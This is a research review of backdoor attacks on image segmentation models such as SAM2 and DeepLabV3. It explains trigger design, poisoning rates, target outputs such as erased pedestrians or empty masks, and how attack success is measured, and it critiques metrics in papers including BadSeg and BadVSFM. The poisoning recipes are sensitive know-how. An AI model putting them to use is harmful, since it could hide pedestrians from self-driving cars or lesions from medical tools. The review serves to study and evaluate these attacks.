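# Backdoor attacks on image segmentation models: how the choice of target output affects success, concealment and detection

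## What a backdoor in a segmentation model does

In computer vision, image segmentation divides a picture into regions by labelling each pixel with what it shows, such as road or pedestrian. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a segmentation model before users deploy it. The backdoored model performs about as well as a clean one on ordinary images. When a particular pattern or object (the trigger) appears in the image, the model produces an output that the attacker chose in advance.

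The attacker can choose from many target outputs, such as an empty mask, a circle in the middle of the frame, a street with one pedestrian missing, or a street with a car that does not exist. The choice affects how reliably the attack works, how well it hides, and what a defender would have to look for.

### Label maps and prompted masks

A semantic segmentation model labels every pixel of an image with exactly one class from a fixed list. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the BadSeg attack, describes the task for an image of H by W pixels and a list of K classes. The model computes a probability for each class at each pixel, then labels the pixel with the most probable class. The resulting grid of labels is called the label map.

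Researchers usually split the classes into two groups. Object classes are countable things with an outline, such as cars and people. Background classes, also called "stuff", are regions such as road, sky and grass. The division is a convention. In the BadSeg experiments, traffic lights, traffic signs and poles belong to the background classes, even though they are countable and have outlines.

Promptable models have no class list. The best known are the Segment Anything Model (SAM) and its successor SAM2, both from Meta. The user indicates an object with a click, a box or a rough mask, and the model returns one binary mask, with 1 on the object's pixels and 0 everywhere else. *SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which an image encoder turns the picture into a grid of numerical features, a prompt encoder does the same for the click or box, and a mask decoder combines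 the two into a mask. SAM2 also handles video by storing features from earlier frames in a memory, so one click in the first frame can be enough to segment the object in the rest of the clip.

The original SAM was built on the assumption that every prompt click has an object under it. In video, an object can disappear behind another, so Ravi and colleagues added an output to SAM2 that predicts whether the object is present in the current frame. "No object" is therefore a normal output for SAM2, which helps an attacker who wants to force that result.

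*SAM 3* (2025) adds text and example images to the clicks and boxes that earlier versions accept as prompts. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes this change as a move from spatial to semantic instructions, where the user asks for "all ripe apples" and the model searches the image for them.

### Triggers and poisoned images

The idea of a backdoor comes from image classifiers, which give a whole picture a single label. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed, first with a handwritten digit classifier, that an attacker could train a network that achieved state-of-the-art performance on the user's training and validation images but misbehaved on inputs the attacker chose. A user who tests such a model on held-out clean images therefore checks only the behaviour that the attacker deliberately left intact. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and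 Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls classification the most extensively studied target and attributes this partly to the availability of standard benchmarks.

People often confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as samples whose classification an attacker can change to any class, often with a tiny alteration. An attacker using adversarial examples alters the input to a sound model, whereas a backdoor attacker alters the model itself so that one simple trigger works on many images.

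Triggers come in two broad kinds, and Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack Against Semantic Segmentation Models*, tried both. One is a pattern that the attacker adds to the picture, in their case a black line eight pixels wide. The general recipe for adding it is a blend,

x′ = (1 − λ)x + λt,

where x is the original image, t the trigger pattern, and λ a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel that sets how opaque the pattern is there. With λ at 1 the pattern replaces the pixel, with λ at 0 the pixel stays as it was, and values in between give a translucent overlay. The other kind is an object that already occurs in photographs, such as a wall or a patch of grass. Then x′ = x: the attacker changes no pixel of the image and rewrites only the labels. These semantic triggers worked less well in the experiments of Li and colleagues, who suggest that networks have more trouble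 memorising them. But nobody who inspects the pictures will find a foreign pattern, because there is none.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker takes some of the training images, makes sure that each contains the trigger, replaces its correct labels with the target output, and returns it to the training set. Ordinary training then fits the network to the correct labels on clean images and the attacker's labels on triggered ones. The poisoning rate is the number of altered images divided by the total number of training images. Cityscapes, a standard set of street scenes, has 2,975 training images, so a rate of 5 per cent means about 149 altered ones. Li and colleagues used 10 per cent for some attacks and nearly 20 per cent for others, and the BadSeg experiments used rates from 5 to 50 per cent, though papers often describe poisoning rates as small. At the upper end of that range, a curator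 who checked a random handful of images would probably see a few altered ones, but might not notice anything wrong with them.

### Two ways in

The first way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. *ConSeg* (Abbasi, Gong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker has no access to the model and uploads doctored images and annotations to the internet, where a developer unknowingly collects them. BadSeg similarly assumes that the attacker cannot see the model's architecture, parameters or training procedure, but can gather comparable images and knows which architectures people commonly use.

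Developers of segmentation models have a good reason to take labels from strangers, because drawing the labels is slow. When Ravi and colleagues built the dataset for SAM2, annotators needed an average of 37.8 seconds per frame even with help from the first SAM.

The second route is a finished model that someone has already tampered with. In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) present an attack called BadVSFM. They assume an attacker who downloads a public model such as SAM2, retrains parts of it on triggered video, and publishes the new weights on a platform such as Hugging Face. They argue that this is realistic in fields where privacy or intellectual property keeps the training videos secret, because the provider releases only the weights and downloaders cannot audit the training data.

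This attacker is much stronger than one who can only upload images, because controlling training includes controlling the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, and so what the network learns to do with the trigger. That extra control seems to matter for promptable models, since a conventional backdoor succeeded on SAM2 about 5 per cent of the time or less in the BadVSFM tests. A low poisoning rate helps an attacker who uploads images to hide, but it doesn't help one who controls training, because the victim never sees the training images.

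### What the attacker can ask for

An attacker who backdoors a classifier with K classes can choose from K target labels. In a semantic segmentation model, the target is a whole label map, and an image W pixels wide and H pixels high has K^(W×H) possible maps. Li and colleagues raise this number because some defences try every possible target in turn. For example, a street scene four pixels wide and four high, with four classes (1 for sidewalk, 2 for road, 3 for car and 4 for person), has 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, possible targets, while a classifier with the same classes has four.

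Nearly all of those are confetti that no attacker would want. The useful ones fall into a few families, and the commonest turns every pixel of one class (the victim class) into another (the target class). Abbasi and colleagues write it as

y_t = y(1 − M) + c_t M.

Here y is the correct label map, c_t is the number of the target class, and M is a grid of the same size with 1 on each pixel of the victim class and 0 elsewhere. The formula applies to each pixel separately. Suppose the attacker wants the person to vanish into the road, so that c_t = 2:

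```
correct map y     M            target map y_t
1 1 1 1           0 0 0 0      1 1 1 1
3 3 2 4           0 0 0 1      3 3 2 2
2 2 2 4           0 0 0 1      2 2 2 2
2 2 3 3           0 0 0 0      2 2 3 3
```

At each of the person's two pixels, the sum is 4 × (1 − 1) + 2 × 1 = 2, the label for road. At a car pixel, it is 3 × (1 − 0) + 2 × 0 = 3, which is still the label for car. Fourteen of the sixteen labels remain correct. A poisoned example for a classifier usually has a single label, which is false, so a segmentation attacker introduces much less label error relative to the size of the effect.

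M also differs from image to image, because it depends on where the person appears. Li and colleagues call such targets sample-specific. They also tested the alternative, a sample-agnostic target, which is the same label map for every triggered image. In that test, their model produced the label map of one particular road scene whenever the trigger was present.

If M marks something other than the whole victim class, the same formula yields most of the other targets that researchers have studied:

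```
all road     person      sidewalk    person      one car
             to car      to road     invented    erased
2 2 2 2      1 1 1 1     2 2 2 2     1 1 1 1     1 1 1 1
2 2 2 2      3 3 2 3     3 3 2 4     3 3 2 4     3 3 2 4
2 2 2 2      2 2 2 3     2 2 2 4     4 2 2 4     2 2 2 4
2 2 2 2      2 2 3 3     2 2 3 3     4 2 3 3     2 2 2 2
```

If M is 1 everywhere, the model labels the entire scene as road. If M covers a patch of empty road and c_t = 4, a second pedestrian appears on the left of the output. If M covers only one of the two cars, that car disappears from the output and the other remains.

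Zhang and colleagues classify the BadSeg attacks by whether the victim and target are objects or background. This gives four combinations: an object swapped for another object, an object erased into background, an object invented on background, and one background mistaken for another. They say that earlier work had concentrated on erasure alone. Most of it had, but in 2021 Li and colleagues had already relabelled people as palms and entire scenes as wall. The driving datasets in the BadSeg experiments have 19 classes, which gives 342 ordered pairs of victim and target, and an attacker has to choose one.

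Besides choosing the classes, an attacker can limit where and when the backdoor acts. In an instance-level attack, only the label of the object that carries the trigger changes, as with the single erased car. The victim class must therefore be countable, which rules out classes such as sky that have no separate instances. In a conditional attack, the trigger works only together with some other feature of the scene. In the BadSeg example, a car is labelled as road only if it is red and carries the trigger.

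Promptable models need a separate treatment, because there are no classes to swap. Suppose a user clicks on the person in the same scene:

```
correct      empty        forced       extra
mask         mask         shape        region
0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
0 0 0 1      0 0 0 0      0 1 1 0      0 0 0 1
0 0 0 1      0 0 0 0      0 1 1 0      1 0 0 1
0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0      1 0 0 0
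```

The main target in the BadVSFM experiments is the empty mask, where the model marks no pixels whatever the user clicks on. Zhang and colleagues also tried a forced shape, a circle in the centre of the frame with a radius of 18 per cent of the image's shorter side (represented by the square block because the grid is so coarse). The SAM version of BadSeg also covers erasure, as well as masks that appear where there is no object and masks with a distorted shape, extent or position.

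An empty mask and an erased pedestrian may have the same consequences for the pedestrian, but they make different demands on the attacker. A semantic model must assign a class to every pixel, so an attacker who erases a person must choose a class to replace them, and a patch of sky in the middle of a road would look odd. An empty binary mask doesn't require this choice. For the forced shape, the model must draw a specific figure in a specific place, regardless of where the object is. Because of these differences, each type of target needs its own formula for measuring the attack's success.

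Abbasi and colleagues give three reasons why segmentation models are generally harder to backdoor than classifiers. First, the attack has to change the predictions for many pixels, typically all those of the victim class, whereas an attack on a classifier changes a single label. Second, segmentation networks use features at several scales and from the whole image, which weakens the effect of a small local trigger. Third, they learn which classes belong together, such as cars and roads, so a relabelled region can conflict with its surroundings. How much this third obstacle matters depends on the target output.

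### What is at stake

In a self-driving car, the planning software uses the label map, so the car may fail to brake for a pedestrian relabelled as road or try to drive on a sidewalk relabelled the same way. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could print the BadSeg trigger as a sticker and put it on the back of a parked vehicle, though their measurements come from dataset images. In medicine, the concern is mostly the second route, because specialists build tools such as MedSAM2 and BioSAM2 on SAM2's public weights. If a backdoored tool returned an empty mask where there should be a lesion, the scan could pass for healthy. The BadVSFM experiments implanted backdoors in both of those models but tested them on two general video collections, DAVIS and LVOS, not on medical images. All of this evidence comes from the laboratory. The real-world cases in NIST's account of evasion attacks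 involve face recognition, phishing pages and malware, not segmentation.

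## How success is counted for different target outputs

Papers on segmentation backdoors report an attack success rate (ASR), usually as a percentage, but its definition depends on the target output. It can be a share of pixels, a share of video frames, or the average overlap between two shapes, so an ASR of 90 in one table and 40 in another may measure different things.

### Three formulas

When the attacker wants one class turned into another, researchers usually count pixels. Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, use

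ASR = N_success / N_victim,

where N_victim is the number of victim-class pixels in the triggered test images, and N_success is the number of those that the model assigns to the target class. Take the small street scene again, where the person has two pixels and the attacker wants both to become road. If the model labels one as road and the other still as person, the ASR is 50 per cent. If it labels the other as sidewalk, the ASR is also 50 per cent, although the person has now vanished completely.

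Zhang and colleagues use the same formula for BadSeg but adapt the denominator to the attack. It includes only the region where the object should appear for an invented object, and only the targeted object's pixels for an instance-level attack.

Large objects dominate the score because the formula pools pixels. Suppose one nearby car covers 50,000 pixels and ten distant cars cover 500 each. A model that erases only the nearby car scores 91 per cent, even though ten of the eleven cars remain in the output.

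The formula also needs labels showing which pixels belong to the victim class. Datasets include these, but Lan and colleagues had none for their outdoor footage of a printed trigger, so they ran a clean model on the 265 extracted frames and used its output instead. The count would therefore leave out any car that the clean model missed.

For BadVSFM, the attack on SAM2, Zhang and colleagues use two other formulas. For the empty-mask target they count frames:

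ASR = (triggered frames in which the model marks no pixel) / (all triggered frames).

For a forced shape they use intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that two masks share divided by the number that at least one of them covers. Identical masks have an IoU of 1, and masks that don't touch have an IoU of 0. Here the model has drawn the right shape one column too far to the right:

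```
target       output
0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
0 1 1 0      0 0 1 1
0 1 1 0      0 0 1 1
0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
```

The masks share two pixels and together cover six, so the IoU is 0.33. The ASR for a forced shape is the mean of this number over all triggered frames.

These two formulas are closely related. With an empty target, the IoU is 0 if the model marks any pixel and 0/0 if it marks none. If we set 0/0 to 1, which is reasonable because the two masks are identical, the mean IoU equals the share of frames in which the model marks nothing. The strictness therefore comes from the empty target, which allows no partial credit.

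It is unclear what the attack success rate (ASR) measures for the SAM version of BadSeg. Zhang and colleagues report values of about 91 per cent for distorted, erased and invented masks, but they define the rate by counting pixels predicted as the target class, and SAM doesn't predict classes.

### Accuracy on everything else

A model that labelled every pixel as road would have a perfect attack success rate (ASR) for turning cars into road, but it would be useless for segmentation. Researchers therefore also measure how well the model performs its intended task.

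The standard score for semantic segmentation is the mean IoU (mIoU), which is the IoU between predicted and correct regions for each class, averaged over the classes. Lan and colleagues call the mIoU on test images without a trigger clean benign accuracy (CBA), and the mIoU on triggered images, ignoring the victim pixels, poisoned benign accuracy (PBA). PBA shows whether the trigger also disturbs parts of the scene that the attacker wanted to leave alone.

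PBA can be lower than CBA even in a model with no backdoor. In Lan and colleagues' Cityscapes tests with DeepLabV3, a widely used segmentation network, the clean model had a CBA of 73.56 per cent and a PBA of 71.43 per cent. They attribute such gaps to the fact that PBA omits the victim class, since models segment some classes better than others. A backdoored model's PBA should therefore be compared with the clean model's PBA. Averaging over classes can also hide damage to a single class. If one of 19 classes fell from an IoU of 0.76 to zero, the mIoU would drop by only 0.04.

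PBA has no equivalent for the BadVSFM targets, because an empty mask or a forced circle sets the value of every pixel in the output, leaving none outside the attack's target. Zhang and colleagues report two scores on clean frames. One is also called mIoU, but it averages over video frames instead of classes. The other is the J&F score from DAVIS, a standard benchmark in which a model receives an object's mask in the first frame of a video and must segment the object in the rest.

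J is the IoU. F concerns the outline. As *The 2017 DAVIS Challenge on Video Object Segmentation* (2017) explains, the benchmark pairs boundary pixels of the predicted mask with boundary pixels of the correct one. Precision P_c is the share of predicted boundary pixels that find a partner, and recall R_c is the share of correct boundary pixels that do. *Efficient Regional Memory Network for Video Object Segmentation* (2021) writes the combination out as

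F = 2 P_c R_c / (P_c + R_c).

J&F is the average of J and F.

### Why the percentages don't compare

In the BadVSFM experiments with point prompts, the empty mask reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 93 per cent and the centred circle reached 42 per cent. Only the empty mask's figure is the percentage of frames on which the attack succeeded.

On a frame of 854 by 480 pixels, the target circle has a radius of 86.4 pixels (18 per cent of the shorter side) and covers about 23,450 pixels, or 5.7 per cent of the frame. If the model draws a perfect circle but places it half a radius (43 pixels) off centre, the two circles share about 16,070 pixels and together cover about 30,840, so the IoU is 0.52 out of 1, although most people who saw that output would say that the backdoor had worked.

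A single stray pixel leaves the score above 0.9999 when the target output is a circle, but counts as a complete failure when the target is an empty mask, even though the object has disappeared for any practical purpose.

An ASR of 42 per cent for the circle could therefore describe very different models. One might draw the circle perfectly on 42 per cent of the frames and miss it entirely on the others. Another might draw a full-sized circle on every frame, always about 56 pixels off centre. If we counted a frame as a success when its IoU was at least 0.5, the first model would score 42 per cent and the second zero. If the second model's circles were 13 pixels closer to the centre, it would score 100 per cent.

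A model that drew a perfect circle on every frame would have to place each one within about 5 pixels of the correct position to reach 93 per cent by the IoU formula. I expect most forced shapes to score lower than empty masks for this reason, whatever the trigger does inside the network.

### Chance levels

A clean model can also produce the attacker's target by accident, so an attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without knowing how often this happens. For class swaps, the accidental rate can be very low. Lan and colleagues found that on triggered images, their clean DeepLabV3 labelled 0.13 per cent of car pixels as road, compared with 93 per cent for a model trained with a fifth of its images poisoned. But the rate depends on the pair of classes, and it would be higher for sidewalk and road if the clean model often confused them. The main BadSeg results list ASRs for backdoored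 models only.

Clean SAM2 returned an empty mask on 2.1 per cent of DAVIS frames with point prompts, and on none with box or mask prompts. The videos were the same for all three prompt types, so the likely cause is the ambiguity of a single click rather than objects having left the frame. This baseline is negligible against an ASR of 93 per cent, but the conventional attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried on the same frames scored only 3.4 to 4.0 per cent, and a clean model produces over half of that without any attack.

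Success is harder to judge for the circle, because people tend to keep whatever they are filming near the middle of the frame, where the circle is. If a rectangular object 200 pixels wide and 300 high is in the centre of the frame, the target circle fits entirely inside it. A clean model that segments the object perfectly would then have an IoU with the circle of 23,450/60,000, or 0.39, which is nearly the reported 42 per cent. Most objects are smaller, larger or further from the centre and would overlap less, but the BadVSFM results include no clean-model figure for the circle.

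A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the trigger works perfectly on a share s of the frames and does nothing on the rest, where the correct mask has an average IoU of c with the circle. Then

ASR = s + (1 − s)c.

With an ASR of 0.42 and an invented value of 0.2 for c, s is 0.275, so the backdoor would have worked on about 28 per cent of the frames.

### Two problems in the BadVSFM formulas

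The first version of the BadVSFM preprint defines the forced-shape ASR as the mean IoU between the prediction P_i and G_i, its symbol for the correct mask, but the sentence below the formula describes a comparison with target masks. The revised version corrects the symbol. The formula as first printed would give the highest success rate to a model unaffected by the trigger.

The J&F score has a more serious problem, which the revision leaves in place. Zhang and colleagues describe F as contour accuracy, but they define precision as |P ∩ G|/|P| and recall as |P ∩ G|/|G|, where |P| is the number of pixels in the whole predicted mask. Those are areas, with no contour involved. Substituting them into the formula for F gives

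F = 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|) = 2J / (1 + J).

J is never more than 1, so this F is never less than J, and the average of the two can't be less than the mIoU. The reported scores for clean SAM2 on DAVIS are all lower:

| Prompt | mIoU | Reported J&F | J&F possible under the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.642 | 0.526 | 0.642 to 0.712 |
| Box | 0.902 | 0.729 | 0.902 to 0.925 |
| Mask | 0.909 | 0.740 | 0.909 to 0.931 |

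The same happens with every attack in the main results for both datasets, so it isn't a typing error in one cell. The most likely explanation is that the evaluation code used a boundary measure, as DAVIS does, and the preprint misdescribes it. A boundary measure can easily fall below the IoU. If a model draws the circle in the right place but with a radius 5 pixels too large, the IoU is 0.89, but the outlines are 5 pixels apart everywhere. F is then 0 if the matching tolerates a gap of 4 pixels, and 1 if it tolerates 5.

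Without the code, we can't tell what tolerance the experiments used or whether this is the explanation. The J&F values may still be useful for comparing rows within the BadVSFM tables if the same code produced them all, but comparing them with DAVIS scores from other papers would be unwise. The mIoU values don't have this problem.

### What a fair comparison would report

All these attacks remove at least part of the correct output, so their damage can be measured on one scale. For each triggered image, the IoU between the backdoored model's output and the correct mask can be compared with the IoU a clean model gets on the same image with the same prompt. An empty mask and a misplaced circle would both count as damage. The BadVSFM tables report overlap with the correct mask only for clean frames.

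How closely the output matches the attacker's target is a separate question, and a mean measures it poorly. Reporting the share of frames with an IoU above 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 would distinguish a model that draws the circle perfectly on some frames from one that draws it slightly wrong on all of them. For empty masks, researchers could report the strict count alongside a looser one that accepts, say, leftovers of up to 1 per cent of the object's area. For class swaps, it would help to count objects as well as pixels, for instance the share of cars that lost at least 90 per cent of their pixels. By that count, the model that erased one large car out of eleven would score 9 per cent instead of 91.

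Each of these figures should be reported with the clean model's result and some measure of spread. Lan and colleagues give means and standard deviations over three repeated tests for some of their results, with standard deviations from about 1 to 4.6 percentage points. The BadVSFM tables contain only single values, so a difference of a point or two between targets or triggers may be noise.

In video, an empty mask shouldn't count as a successful attack on frames where the object is out of sight. Video benchmarks have begun to treat such frames separately. According to the *LSVOS 2025 Challenge Report* (2025), which describes a video segmentation competition, the MOSEv2 dataset includes measures for objects that disappear and reappear. A test of the empty-mask target could borrow this idea by counting only the frames in which the object is visible.

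## Erasing, inventing and swapping objects

In 2021, Li and colleagues compared three target outputs on the same three networks. They trained DeepLabV3, DenseASPP and DANet on ADE20K, a large set of indoor and outdoor scenes. The table gives the range of attack success rates (ASR) across the networks, in per cent.

| Target output | Black line as trigger | Object as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel becomes wall | 99.2 to 99.8 | 50.9 to 71.6 |
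| Label map of one road scene | 96.9 to 98.8 | 63.3 to 70.2 |
| People become palm trees | 77.9 to 83.2 | 71.9 to 76.1 |

When the trigger was a black line, making the network label the whole image as wall was easier than making it label only the people as palm trees, even though the palm-tree attack used nearly twice as many poisoned images. The all-wall output is the same for every image, so the network only has to detect the line. For the palm-tree attack, it must also find the people, and it will probably fail to relabel anyone it would have missed in a clean image. Part of the gap arises because real walls count towards the all-wall score, so a clean model scores 15 to 17 per cent on that target, compared with zero on the palm-tree target.

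When the trigger was an object already in the photograph (a wall, or grass for the road scene), the palm-tree attack did best. Li and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but their choice of images suggests a reason. They poisoned only images that contained both a wall and a person, so images with a wall and no person kept their correct labels. Those images contradict the rule "where there is a wall, everything is wall", but not the rule "where there is a wall, people are palms", because they contain nobody to relabel. The accuracy on clean images fits this explanation. The all-wall models with an object trigger lost 6 to 7 points of pixel accuracy, while the palm-tree models lost about 1.5.

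### A trigger that stays off the object

Lan and colleagues designed their Influencer Backdoor Attack (IBA), presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, for an attacker who can tape a picture to a lamp post but can't control where the cars will be. The trigger is a small Hello Kitty picture that covers about 0.6 per cent of a Cityscapes image. It can be on the road, a wall or a tree, but never on a car, and it makes the model label the cars as road. This is possible because a segmentation network uses the surroundings of each pixel to label it.

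Lan and colleagues tried three ways of preparing the poisoned images. The first put the trigger in a random place, and the second put it as near as possible to a car. The third put it in a random place and also scrambled some unrelated labels, which pushes the network to use more of the scene. The results below are for DeepLabV3 with 5 per cent of the images poisoned.

| Preparation of the training images | ASR with the trigger within 60 pixels of a car | ASR at 120 to 150 pixels |
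|---|---|---|
| Random place | 62% | 55% |
| Next to a car | 82% | 46% |
| Random place, scrambled labels | 92% | 91% |

A network trained with the trigger only beside cars learns a rule that fails when the trigger is further away. The appendix gives lower figures for the last row (90 and 84 per cent), identical to those it gives for twice the poisoning rate, so one set is probably a copying error. Either way, the figures for this version fall much less with distance than those for the second.

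The ASR also depends on the type of network. With 1 per cent of the images poisoned and the trigger in a random place, it was 28 per cent for DeepLabV3 and 63 per cent for SegFormer. SegFormer is a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image to each other directly.

For an outdoor test, Lan and colleagues printed the trigger on a sheet 84 centimetres square and filmed it on roads and trees. The three versions scored 60, 64 and 64 per cent, compared with 72, 87 and 95 per cent on digital images at the same poisoning rate. The more elaborate versions therefore lost most of their advantage outdoors, where the lighting and the size of the trigger in the frame varied.

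The Object-Free Backdoor Attack (OFBA), which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, does the opposite and requires the trigger to be on the victim object. According to Abbasi and colleagues, the trigger can be on any object during training, and the trained model then mislabels whichever object carries it. The attacker can therefore choose the victim class after the model is in use.

Two rival groups have rerun OFBA. Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 79 per cent, against 83 per cent for IBA. Lan and colleagues measured 60 per cent, against 62 per cent for the basic version of IBA. They state in the caption that they poisoned 10 per cent of the images, but the IBA figures they list beside OFBA's come from their 5 per cent runs. If they did run OFBA at 10 per cent, its result should be compared with the 72 per cent that IBA reached at that rate.

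### Four directions

The BadSeg preprint of March 2026 covers four directions of change, each with one pair of classes. Zhang and colleagues tested them on BDD100K, a set of driving scenes, with three networks:

| Direction | Change | ConvNeXt-T | PSPNet | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping one object for another | car to person | 93.5% | 90.9% | 93.7% |
| Erasing an object | car to road | 94.3% | 93.3% | 91.0% |
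| Inventing an object | road to car | 98.4% | 97.8% | 95.9% |
| Relabelling background | sidewalk to road | 93.2% | 93.2% | 90.5% |

Inventing a car has the highest ASR on all three networks. The order of the other three attacks varies by network, and the gaps between them are small.

The directions differ more in how much the trigger's position matters. With ConvNeXt-T, Zhang and colleagues moved the trigger from the centre of the car to a random place on it, and then to a random place outside it. The ASR fell from 93.5 to 92.8 and then 90.2 per cent for swapping, and from 94.3 to 88.9 and then 70.1 per cent for erasing. The researchers conclude that erasing works best with the trigger on the object, but they don't explain why swapping is so much less sensitive to position.

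I doubt that this holds for erasure in general. When Lan and colleagues put their trigger on the cars instead, the ASR changed by less than half a percentage point at every poisoning rate from 1 to 20 per cent. Zhang and colleagues reran IBA on their own data and network with the trigger near the cars, and it scored 83 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for their own trigger outside the car. Zhang and colleagues' trigger is translucent and its size depends on the width of the object, so it is tiny for distant cars. A trigger that small and faint may need to be on the car to have much effect, though a bolder one can work near it.

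Relabelling the sidewalk seems to need several triggers. The ASR was 48.6 per cent with one trigger, 93.2 per cent with five and 94.9 per cent with ten. The preprint lists ten as the chosen number, but the ASR in its main results matches the five-trigger run. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to coverage, since a sidewalk can stretch across much of the frame. For the other three directions, extra triggers slightly lowered the ASR.

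But Lan and colleagues turned sidewalk into road with a single trigger and reached 93.5 per cent. Their trigger was about 5 per cent of the image's width, while the BadSeg triggers for the same swap were at most 2.5 per cent. The total area of the triggers may therefore matter more than their number. The networks and datasets also differ, so only a test that varied both size and number could show which matters more.

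When a model erases a car, the car's own pixels mark the area to change, but nothing in the picture shows where to invent a car on an empty road. The model has to get the position and outline from the trigger, or from a pattern learned in training, such as always drawing the car in the same part of the road.

### One car among several

All the attacks described so far can affect every member of the victim class at once. If every car vanishes from a street scene, the output looks odd, and a system that compares successive frames might detect the change. Erasing only one car is less conspicuous.

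In *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) backdoored segmentation models that combine images from an ordinary camera and a thermal one. The trigger is a coloured texture in the camera image and a black-and-white checkerboard in the thermal image. They kept the checkerboard simple so that an attacker could in principle build it from heating devices or cooling materials. In each poisoned pair of images, they put the trigger at the centre of one victim object and changed only that object's labels.

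With 5 per cent of the training pairs poisoned (only about 61 pairs in the FMB dataset and 39 in MFNet), the ASR was 86.6 per cent on FMB and 85.1 per cent on MFNet. A plain Hello Kitty trigger scored 65.5 and 81.4 per cent, so optimising the texture helped a lot on FMB and little on MFNet. The texture also affects models that have no backdoor, because Jiao and colleagues optimised it to resemble the target class according to a clean network. On FMB, a clean model gave 9 per cent of the victim pixels the target label.

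These scores probably overstate the attack's success somewhat. Jiao and colleagues excluded any object with less than twice the trigger's area when they poisoned the training images. If they chose the test objects in the same way, the results leave out distant cars. Their evidence that neighbouring cars are unaffected consists mainly of example images. In one, a trigger on either of two cars changes only that car, and triggers on both change both.

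In a similar test in the BadSeg experiments, Zhang and colleagues targeted a single car, swapping it with an ASR of 89.3 per cent and erasing it with 90.8 per cent. ASR here counts only the targeted car's pixels, so it doesn't measure whether the other cars survived. Poisoned benign accuracy (PBA), the mean IoU on the rest of the triggered image, provides indirect evidence. If the backdoor had erased all the other cars too, the IoU for the car class would have collapsed, lowering the mean over 19 classes by up to 5 points. PBA was only 0.4 points below the accuracy on clean images for the erased car, but 1.8 points below for the swapped car, so swapping could have damaged more of the other cars. This reasoning assumes that PBA includes the untargeted cars, as its definition seems to imply.

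It is also unclear whether the ordinary, class-wide attack uses one trigger to change every car in the scene or a separate trigger for each car. The reported ASRs are exactly the same for the run with one trigger per image and the run that targets all cars. The difference matters to a defender because, if one trigger is enough, a single sticker could erase every car in the scene from the model's output.

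In the conditional attack, the trigger is meant to work only on red cars. As Zhang and colleagues raised the share of poisoned images that met this condition from 1 to 25 per cent, the ASR rose from 95.2 to 99.2 per cent for swapping and from 89.7 to 92.0 per cent for erasing.

These figures show that triggered red cars change, but a model that ignored colour and changed every triggered car could score just as well. To show that the condition works, the preprint would also have to report how often triggered blue cars and untriggered red cars change. It gives neither rate, so its claim that the condition makes the attack harder to notice remains untested.

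### Does the direction matter?

The four BadSeg directions are only 5 points apart on ConvNeXt-T, but the choice of victim makes a far larger difference within a single direction. When Zhang and colleagues turned objects into road, the ASR was 94 per cent for cars, 80 for bicycles, 75 for people, 41 for riders and 1 for trains. They attribute the failure with trains to the rarity of trains in the dataset. If they had chosen riders to represent erasure, erasure would have looked like by far the hardest direction.

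Lan and colleagues tested eight single pairs with one method and one poisoning rate (15 per cent), which allows a second comparison:

| Direction | Pairs and ASR |
|---|---|
| Relabelling background | sidewalk to road 93%, building to sky 92%, sky to road 83% |
| Erasing an object | truck to building 86%, car to road 82%, person to road 75%, rider to road 64% |
| Swapping one object for another | bus to truck 75% |

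Here, relabelling background scores highest, although it scored lowest on two of the three BadSeg networks. The ranges for background and erasure overlap, and swapping has only one pair. In Jiao and colleagues' experiments, turning a car into a person (86.9 per cent) was about as easy as turning it into road (88.4) and easier than turning it into sky (80.3). How similarly the network represents the two classes may explain some of these differences better than the direction of the change does.

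Invented objects lead more consistently, but their lead depends partly on which pixels Zhang and colleagues count. The erasure score includes every car in the image, even the smallest ones in the distance. For an invented car, the attacker chooses the region that counts and can avoid the small, half-hidden shapes that make erasure hard. A fairer test would invent cars with the same sizes and positions as the erased ones. It would also use more than one pair of classes, since road to car is the only invention in the main results.

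An attacker targeting medical images has the same choice between hiding something and inventing it. FIBA, a 2022 backdoor attack on medical image analysis, included kidney tumour segmentation. The driving results don't reliably predict how well an attacker could hide a lesion, which is often small and may appear in few of the training scans. If rarity protected the trains, it might protect some lesions as well. It would also make a successful attack harder to spot in the average accuracy.

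### One attack, scores from 18 to 96 per cent

Later papers use the attack by Li and colleagues as a baseline but report very different results for it. Zhang and colleagues call it HBA and report an ASR of 18 per cent, while Abbasi and colleagues call it FGBA and give 73.7 per cent in their introduction.

The second figure is one of the lowest of 18 results, which range from 71 to 96 per cent and average 83. It belongs to a network called CFNet, trained to turn riders into road. The reruns also differ in other ways:

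| Experiment | Trigger | Change | Dataset | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | black line | person to palm | ADE20K | 78 to 83% |
| Li and colleagues | object in the scene | person to palm | ADE20K | 72 to 76% |
| Abbasi and colleagues | object in the scene | three pairs | three datasets | 71 to 96% |
| Lan and colleagues | black line | car to road | Cityscapes | 35% |
| Zhang and colleagues | black line | object to background | BDD100K | 18% |

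The two conflicting reruns differ most obviously in their triggers, one an object and the other a line, but this can't fully explain their results because the line worked better than the object in the original experiments. Lan and colleagues poisoned only 5 per cent of their images, compared with nearly 20 per cent in the original, which may account for much of their low score. The BadSeg comparison appears to use 20 per cent, so its score of 18 is probably not due to a shortage of poisoned images.

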